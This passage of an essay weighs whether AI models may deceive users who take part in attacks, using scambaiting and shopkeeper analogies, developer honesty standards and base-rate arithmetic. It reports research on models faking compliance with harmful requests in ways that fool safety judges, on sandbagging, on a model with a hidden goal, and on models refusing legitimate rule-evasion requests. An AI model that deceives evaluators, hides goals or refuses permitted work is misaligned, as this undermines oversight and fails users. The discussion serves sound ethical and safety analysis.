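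But locating a compound is often unnecessary. Some cover more than 500 acres and show up in satellite images, and they survive partly because officials protect them. Deception could be more useful for finding the smaller operations that OHCHR describes in flats, houses and hotels.

A raid can also leave the workers worse off. Survivors said that operators often knew about raids in advance and moved or hid people. Many compounds reopened soon afterwards with new recruits. Police arrested some of the people who got out. *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (Mahtani, 2026) reports that Cambodia's crackdown left thousands of foreign workers stranded on the streets of Phnom Penh. One survivor said that after her sister tried to arrange her own escape, guards beat her, shocked her with a taser and locked her up without food for seven days.

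| Method | Does it deceive the worker? | Main benefit | Main danger to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | No | Protects the person he was writing to | A missed target, if it stops enough of his messages |
| Wasting time | Yes, for as long as possible | Keeps him from other victims | A missed target, and punishment for it |
| Getting account details | Yes, until he gives them | Protects everyone who would have paid into the account | Blame for losing the account, or charges if it is in his name |
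| Locating the compound | Yes, until he reveals enough | Could free him and end the fraud there | A failed raid, or arrest after a successful one |

Blocking should come first because it involves no deception and is the least dangerous to the worker. Where blocking is not enough, a short deception that targets the gang's accounts is easier to defend than a long one that wastes the worker's time. Trying to locate a compound is worth the risk only if someone is ready to free the workers and look after them, and can keep the plan from officials who might warn the operators.

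Telling the worker the truth and offering him help could put him in danger. Survivors described constant surveillance at their desks and punishment for trying to contact aid groups, so a guard could easily read the offer before the worker did. If a scambaiter appears to be talking to a captive, it may have to keep pretending to be a retired teacher to protect him, at least until it can end the conversation without giving him away.

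## Whether an AI assistant may deceive a user who takes part in an attack

A scambaiting program writes to people who are trying to rob strangers, but most people who talk to an AI system want its help, and a few want help with an attack. An assistant can openly refuse such a user, or it can pretend to help and give him something useless, as HoneyTrap does. Two leading developers tell their assistants not to lie to users, but researchers have found that some models give fake answers without being designed to.

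### What developers ask of their assistants

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 standard for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". They rule out white lies, such as claiming to love a gift you dislike, and true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. They want honesty to work much like one of their few absolute limits, such as never giving serious help to people who want to build mass-casualty weapons, though it is not on that list.

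Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, as long as it is open about not helping. It may not *sandbag*, which means doing a task badly on purpose while implying that this is its best work. HoneyTrap's decoys come close to sandbagging. A company that builds a product on Claude may narrow the topics it covers, but may not tell it to give users false information that could deceive them. Users should also be able to find out what Claude will not help with so that they can look elsewhere, although this is useful to attackers too.

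A user's harmful intent affects whether Claude should help him, but not whether it should be honest with him. Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but it should refuse if he says he wants the knife to kill his sister, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he then says he was joking. Askell and Carlsmith add that someone who gets help by telling a false story takes on at least part of the responsibility for any harm. McMahan would probably agree about the responsibility, but Askell and Carlsmith do not conclude that Claude may lie to this person in return.

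They make no exception for a user's role in an attack or for how blameworthy he is. Their definition of deception comes closest to one, because it covers only false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if he understood what was happening. A trafficked scam worker might well consent to a trick that led to his rescue, but a murderer would never consent to a fake recipe for poison, so the definition oddly protects the murderer more than the trafficked worker.

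The standard applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. It therefore doesn't settle whether anyone may build a honeypot.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which sets default behaviours on honesty, among other things (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The 2025 version has a "user-level" rule against lying (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). A user can set the rule aside with an explicit instruction, for instance to play a bluffing game, and so can a company that builds a product on the model. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a stricter limit on OpenAI's own products. Customisation and personalisation of those products should never override any principle above the lowest level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow this limit but does not require it.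 Because the rule against lying is above the lowest level, OpenAI could hardly tailor ChatGPT to lie to people it suspected of taking part in an attack, however guilty they were, without breaking its own limit.

### Models that fake compliance

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models answered harmful requests with text that sounded harmful but was subtly wrong or otherwise useless. In the main experiment, according to Papernotes' summary, the researchers told each model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, and gave examples of a fake answer, a refusal and a real answer. The model then reasoned about which value to give up, chose one of the three types of response and wrote it.

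The researchers tested more than 80 models, and many of the leading ones chose the fake answer. Grok 3 hardly ever did, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. More capable models were not clearly more likely to choose the fake answer, but they wrote more convincing ones. The researchers checked whether the type of training, the ability to reason or a general tendency to lie explained the differences between models, and none did.

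The prompt listed faking as one of three options, with balanced arguments for each, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user gets a fake answer.

Its results are more worrying for people who test models. Developers often use a second AI system, called a judge, to read a model's answers and decide whether an attack has succeeded. Panfilov and colleagues told models to write fake harmful answers, removed any plain refusals and gave the rest to several widely used judges. The fakes fooled all of them, including two designed to measure whether an answer would be useful to an attacker. A laboratory that relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that a model was giving out real weapon recipes.

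The researchers could still detect the fakes with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that work from the numbers a model computes while it writes rather than from the text. On three open models, the probes flagged at least 99.6 per cent of the fake answers and between 0.5 and 4.8 per cent of ordinary ones.

Few people can check whether a recipe for a nerve agent is wrong, so the researchers also tested the probes on arithmetic. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) had introduced EvilMath, a set of harmless maths problems reworded to mention dangerous subjects. For example, a problem about apples might become one about explosives but keep the same answer. The probes did fairly well on large models but failed on small ones. When the researchers altered a model's internal numbers in the direction the probe had found, the share of deliberately wrong answers rose from about 52 to 96 per cent, and altering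 them in the opposite direction cut it to 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the probe had found part of what causes the faking. But users without access to a model's internals can't use a probe to check whether an answer is real.

When newer models refuse a request, they usually say so. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 98 per cent of GPT-5.3's refusals and 96 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were explicit, up from 90 per cent for GPT-4o and 80 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers counted only the refusals they recognised, and they would probably have mistaken a convincing fake answer for help.

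Some safety training also seems to produce fake answers as a side effect. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers used probes as a training signal to make models less harmful. The models learned to change the subject, write broken text, or give answers that looked compliant but contained no usable instructions. Explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of the selected models' responses. When the researchers trained models against dishonesty in the same way, the answers stayed coherent and became more candid.

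*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on models with secrets to keep. One model had a hidden goal that was active only for business customers. It gave the same denial to everyone, which was a lie to business customers but true for free users. The probe classed the denial to free users as honest. A developer could use such tools to enforce a ban on deception, even when the text alone doesn't show that a model has broken the ban.

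### The case for going by the user's role

Suppose a man asks a shopkeeper for rat poison and lets slip that he plans to kill his wife with it. If the shopkeeper refuses, he will try another shop, so she sells him icing sugar in an unmarked tin. He believes he has bought poison, and his wife lives. Hardly anyone would say that the shopkeeper had wronged him.

A rule based on the user's role in an attack explains this verdict without judging how culpable he is. An assistant can often infer his role from what he asks for, but it usually can't tell whether he is wicked, misled or acting under threat. Even if a blackmailer has forced the husband to do it, his wife is in the same danger and the sugar still protects her.

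Unlike a refusal, the sugar also stops the man from trying the next shop. Similarly, a user who is refused help with malware may turn to a downloadable model with weaker safeguards.

Refusals can even help attackers improve. Some jailbreaks come from programs that reword a request thousands of times and keep the changes that bring them closer to a harmful answer. Panfilov and colleagues tested a honeypot against one such program by instructing a model to give fake answers. The program settled on wordings that a standard judge counted as successes, but the probes classed 96 per cent of the resulting answers as fake. An attacker running the program would have stopped searching without getting a usable answer.

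A request shows only the role a user appears to have in an attack. A novelist and a poisoner can type the same sentence, though the novelist has no role in any attack. A rule that permits deceiving users because of their role in one does not permit deceiving the novelist. An assistant that tries to follow the rule will deceive her anyway, because her request looks the same as the poisoner's.

Requests for help breaking a rule are particularly easy to misread. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) put 14,650 requests to 18 configurations of language models. Each asked for help getting round a rule that did not deserve obedience, such as one imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule, but they often still did not help. The coerced conscript from the river might ask an assistant how to get past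 an army checkpoint. If it refuses, he can ask a friend, but if it mistakes him for a smuggler and invents a safe route, the guards may shoot him.

Even when an assistant identifies a user's role correctly, the rule may permit too much. Suppose a laboratory technician asks for help converting the quantities in a recipe, without knowing that her employer is making a bomb. Her part in the attack may be essential, so the rule would let the assistant give her the wrong numbers. But a subtly wrong recipe can still be dangerous, and if the mixture explodes, it will probably injure her rather than her employer.

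### The case for going by blame

The technician has done nothing to lose her claim to an honest answer. Neither has a trafficked scam worker who asks an assistant to correct the English in a love letter while a guard stands behind him, at least if duress fully excuses him. But the propagandist who asks for a moving account of a massacre that never happened knows what it is for, and he would have little ground for complaint if the assistant deliberately wrote a dull one without telling him. The best argument for a blame rule is that it gives the right answer in all three cases, provided one knows the facts.

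A responsibility rule would protect slightly fewer people, because it probably leaves the scam worker liable to some deception. The technician would keep her rights because she could not foresee any danger, and the same is true of McMahan's man with the rigged phone.

The blame rule also protects testers, who deliberately write what an attacker would write. A fake answer wrongs the tester and defeats the purpose of her work, which is to find out what the model would do for a real attacker. A developer could not rely on its model to deceive attackers and be honest with testers based on their messages, because attackers would copy anything that identified the testers.

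An assistant rarely has the facts it would need to follow a rule based on blame. The man who wants to kill his sister has stated his intention, which is about as good as the evidence in a chat gets, but he may be drunk, mentally ill or writing a play. Facts that would excuse a user, such as what his employer told him or whether someone is coercing him, are unlikely to appear in his messages, and if the assistant asks about them, a guilty user is likely to lie.

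In practice, an assistant that followed the blame rule would deceive almost nobody, except where deception was clearly the lesser evil. Someone who accepts the rule might be happy with that result.

### The case for refusing openly

The woman in the wood hung up her hat because a man was shooting at her and she had no gentler way to stop him. An assistant usually does have a gentler way, because the harm it has to prevent depends on its own help, which it can withhold. A person is liable to be deceived only if the deception is necessary, and on this argument it isn't, whatever the user's role or degree of blame. Askell and Carlsmith make the related point that Claude can always keep within their absolute limits by refusing.

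A refusal also treats a wrongly suspected user much better than deception does, because, like the history student, she knows to look elsewhere. She may still get a partial answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports how nine models answered the same questions when the user gave no motive, a harmless one or a malicious one. The models sometimes gave partial answers instead of full help or a flat refusal, though less often than they refused in other ways. Without deceiving anyone, an assistant could explain in general terms how a poison affects the body and say that it will leave out doses.

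Askell and Carlsmith point out that because Claude talks to so many people, its choices work more like policies than individual decisions, and a lie that seems right in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. If people know that an assistant sometimes fakes its answers, they have to wonder about every answer.

An assistant willing to lie to bad people could also be abused by anyone able to make a good person look bad. An abusive husband might tell the family's shared assistant that his wife is planning to poison him, so that it misleads her when she asks about her medication. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they think firm commitments make sense where people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the assistant in this way.

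They also say that training a model in even a narrow habit often affects its behavior broadly. A model that learns to give terrorists fake recipes might start to fake other things. Panfilov and colleagues raise the same worry about honeypots.

The weak point in the argument is the claim that refusing stops the harm. Refusing stops the assistant from contributing, but if the attacker can get what he wants elsewhere, it won't stop the attack, while a decoy might. So deception may sometimes pass the test of necessity, depending on how long the attacker keeps believing the decoy. Once attackers know that an assistant gives fake answers, a careful attacker will check the assistant's recipe with a second model. The novelist has no reason to check, so over time decoys may fool attackers less often than they fool people like her.

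### How far the analogy with war holds

A user does not belong to an enemy force, so a rule that permits deception based on enemy status does not apply to him. It would apply only if everyone who asks about explosives counted as a member of an enemy force.

The user has not entered a contest either, as boxers do and as soldiers are supposed to have done. A user who lies first most plausibly waives the right not to be deceived. Many jailbreaks depend on a false story, and someone who pretends to be a nurse to find out lethal doses can hardly object if the assistant deceives them in return. But a real nurse would use the same words, and she has not waived that right.

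Most importantly, the user came because someone offered to help him. The officer in the column never relied on the defenders' goodwill, and he could have sent out a scout. An assistant that hides a decoy inside an offer of help is more like Vattel's English frigate, which pretended to be in distress to lure rescuers. Grotius allowed false statements to an enemy but not false promises. A developer that publishes a standard of honesty has arguably made a promise to every user of its product, so a decoy would be closer to a fake truce than to a false report about a bridge.

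Rather than make a promise it would break, the developer could announce that people who ask for dangerous things may get false answers. This would be more honest, but few people read such announcements, and those who did would still not know which of the answers they received were false.

None of this restores the rights of someone who really is planning a massacre. A poisoner who walks into a shop as a customer is still not entitled to the truth about the icing sugar. But it does change how easily the deceiver can tell whom she is dealing with, and how much damage she does if she is wrong. The assistant can also nearly always refuse, whereas the radio operator at the river had no honest way to halt the tanks.

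### If one user in a hundred is an attacker

Suppose that 1 per cent of an assistant's users are attackers, as in the HoneyTrap example, but that the detector is slightly better. It catches 95 per cent of them and still wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. These are invented figures, and rather generous to the detector. Out of 10,000 users, it flags 95 attackers and, as before, 198 innocent people. The share of flagged users who are attackers is therefore

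95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 0.32.

About two-thirds of the people who would get a decoy are innocent. The result depends heavily on how common attackers are:

| Attackers among all users | Attackers among flagged users |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% |

The defenders at the river are near the bottom of this table, or below it, because almost everyone in the column they face is taking part in an invasion. An assistant for the general public is probably near the top. If one user in a hundred is an attacker, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for nine out of ten flagged users to be attackers.

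A blame rule makes the figures worse. If a fifth of the 95 attackers are dupes or captives with full excuses, only 76 of the 293 flagged users are to blame, or about 26 per cent.

These figures do not show by themselves that the assistant should never use decoys. It also flags 198 innocent people if it refuses, and they lose something then too. Let *b* be the extra harm that a decoy prevents per attacker, compared with a refusal, and let *c* be the extra harm that it does to each innocent person. Decoys come out ahead only if

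95 × *b* > 198 × *c*,

so *b* has to be more than about 2.1 times *c*. For someone asking how to pick a lock, *b* is close to zero, since a refusal does nearly as well. For someone trying to culture a dangerous virus, *b* could be enormous, and the sum might favour a decoy even with many more false alarms.

The calculation leaves out trust and assumes that false alarms fall on people at random. Some people's jobs require them to ask alarming questions. If a hospital pharmacist asks 50 a year, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of setting off the detector, her chance of getting at least one decoy that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. She would have to stop using the assistant for anything that mattered. If the assistant refused instead of giving decoys, a false alarm would only annoy her, about once a year on average.

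### When a refusal warns the attacker

Suppose a man tells an assistant he has hidden a canister of gas in the ventilation of a railway station and needs help with the timer. He says that if it refuses, he will know someone suspects him, and he will go back and open the valve by hand. Staff who monitor the service have already called the police, who need forty minutes to clear the station. Plausible but useless instructions would keep him busy for that long.

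If his story is true, a role rule, a responsibility rule and a culpability rule all permit the lie. The lie is also necessary, because a refusal would set off the attack, and it is plainly proportionate. It wrongs him no more than the hat on the branch wronged the gunman. If someone turned out to be holding his children hostage, the lie might wrong him, but saving a station full of people would justify it as the lesser evil.

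The published standards give less clear guidance. Askell and Carlsmith's "basically never" leaves a little room for deception. But their absolute limits forbid Claude to help with an attack and do not direct it to prevent one. Askell and Carlsmith accept that this will sometimes have bad results, because they want Claude to be predictable.

An assistant can stall the user honestly in some ways. It can ask where the canister is and what is in it, since the answers would help the police, and it can try to talk him out of the plan. It need not mention that anyone has called the police. A bare refusal might also alarm him less than he claims, because assistants refuse so many harmless requests that he could infer little from one more. But if he asks directly whether it is going to help him, it will soon run out of honest answers that keep him talking.

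The base rate matters less here than in ordinary cases. Suppose that one conversation in a million is like this one, and that a detector catches it but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. There would be about 100 false alarms for each real attack. If each false alarm took up forty minutes of someone's time, the total would be about 67 hours, which is a small loss compared with the lives of a crowd.

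The harm would be much greater if one of those hundred people were an engineer trying to shut off a real gas leak. A lie that only causes delay, such as claiming that the answer will take a few minutes to work out, is therefore much easier to defend than false technical advice. It may work just as well against the man at the station, at least for a while.

It would be better still if the assistant didn't have to decide. The staff who called the police can read the conversation and take it over, as a negotiator might take over a telephone call. They may know things the assistant doesn't, and they can answer for the lie afterwards. Skerker similarly wants a senior officer to review any deceptive message before an army sends it. The man would still be deceived, but nobody would have had to train an assistant to deceive users whenever it judged the stakes high enough.

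The remaining case is the night when nobody is on duty. Training the assistant to lie in that case might save the people in the station. But testers, pranksters and people trying to manipulate the assistant will describe such a station far more often than real attackers will, and some of them will do it to make the assistant lie to somebody else. Unless developers can show that an assistant trained this way would lie only in real emergencies, it should probably stall for as long as it can without lying, even though people may sometimes die whom a lie would have saved.
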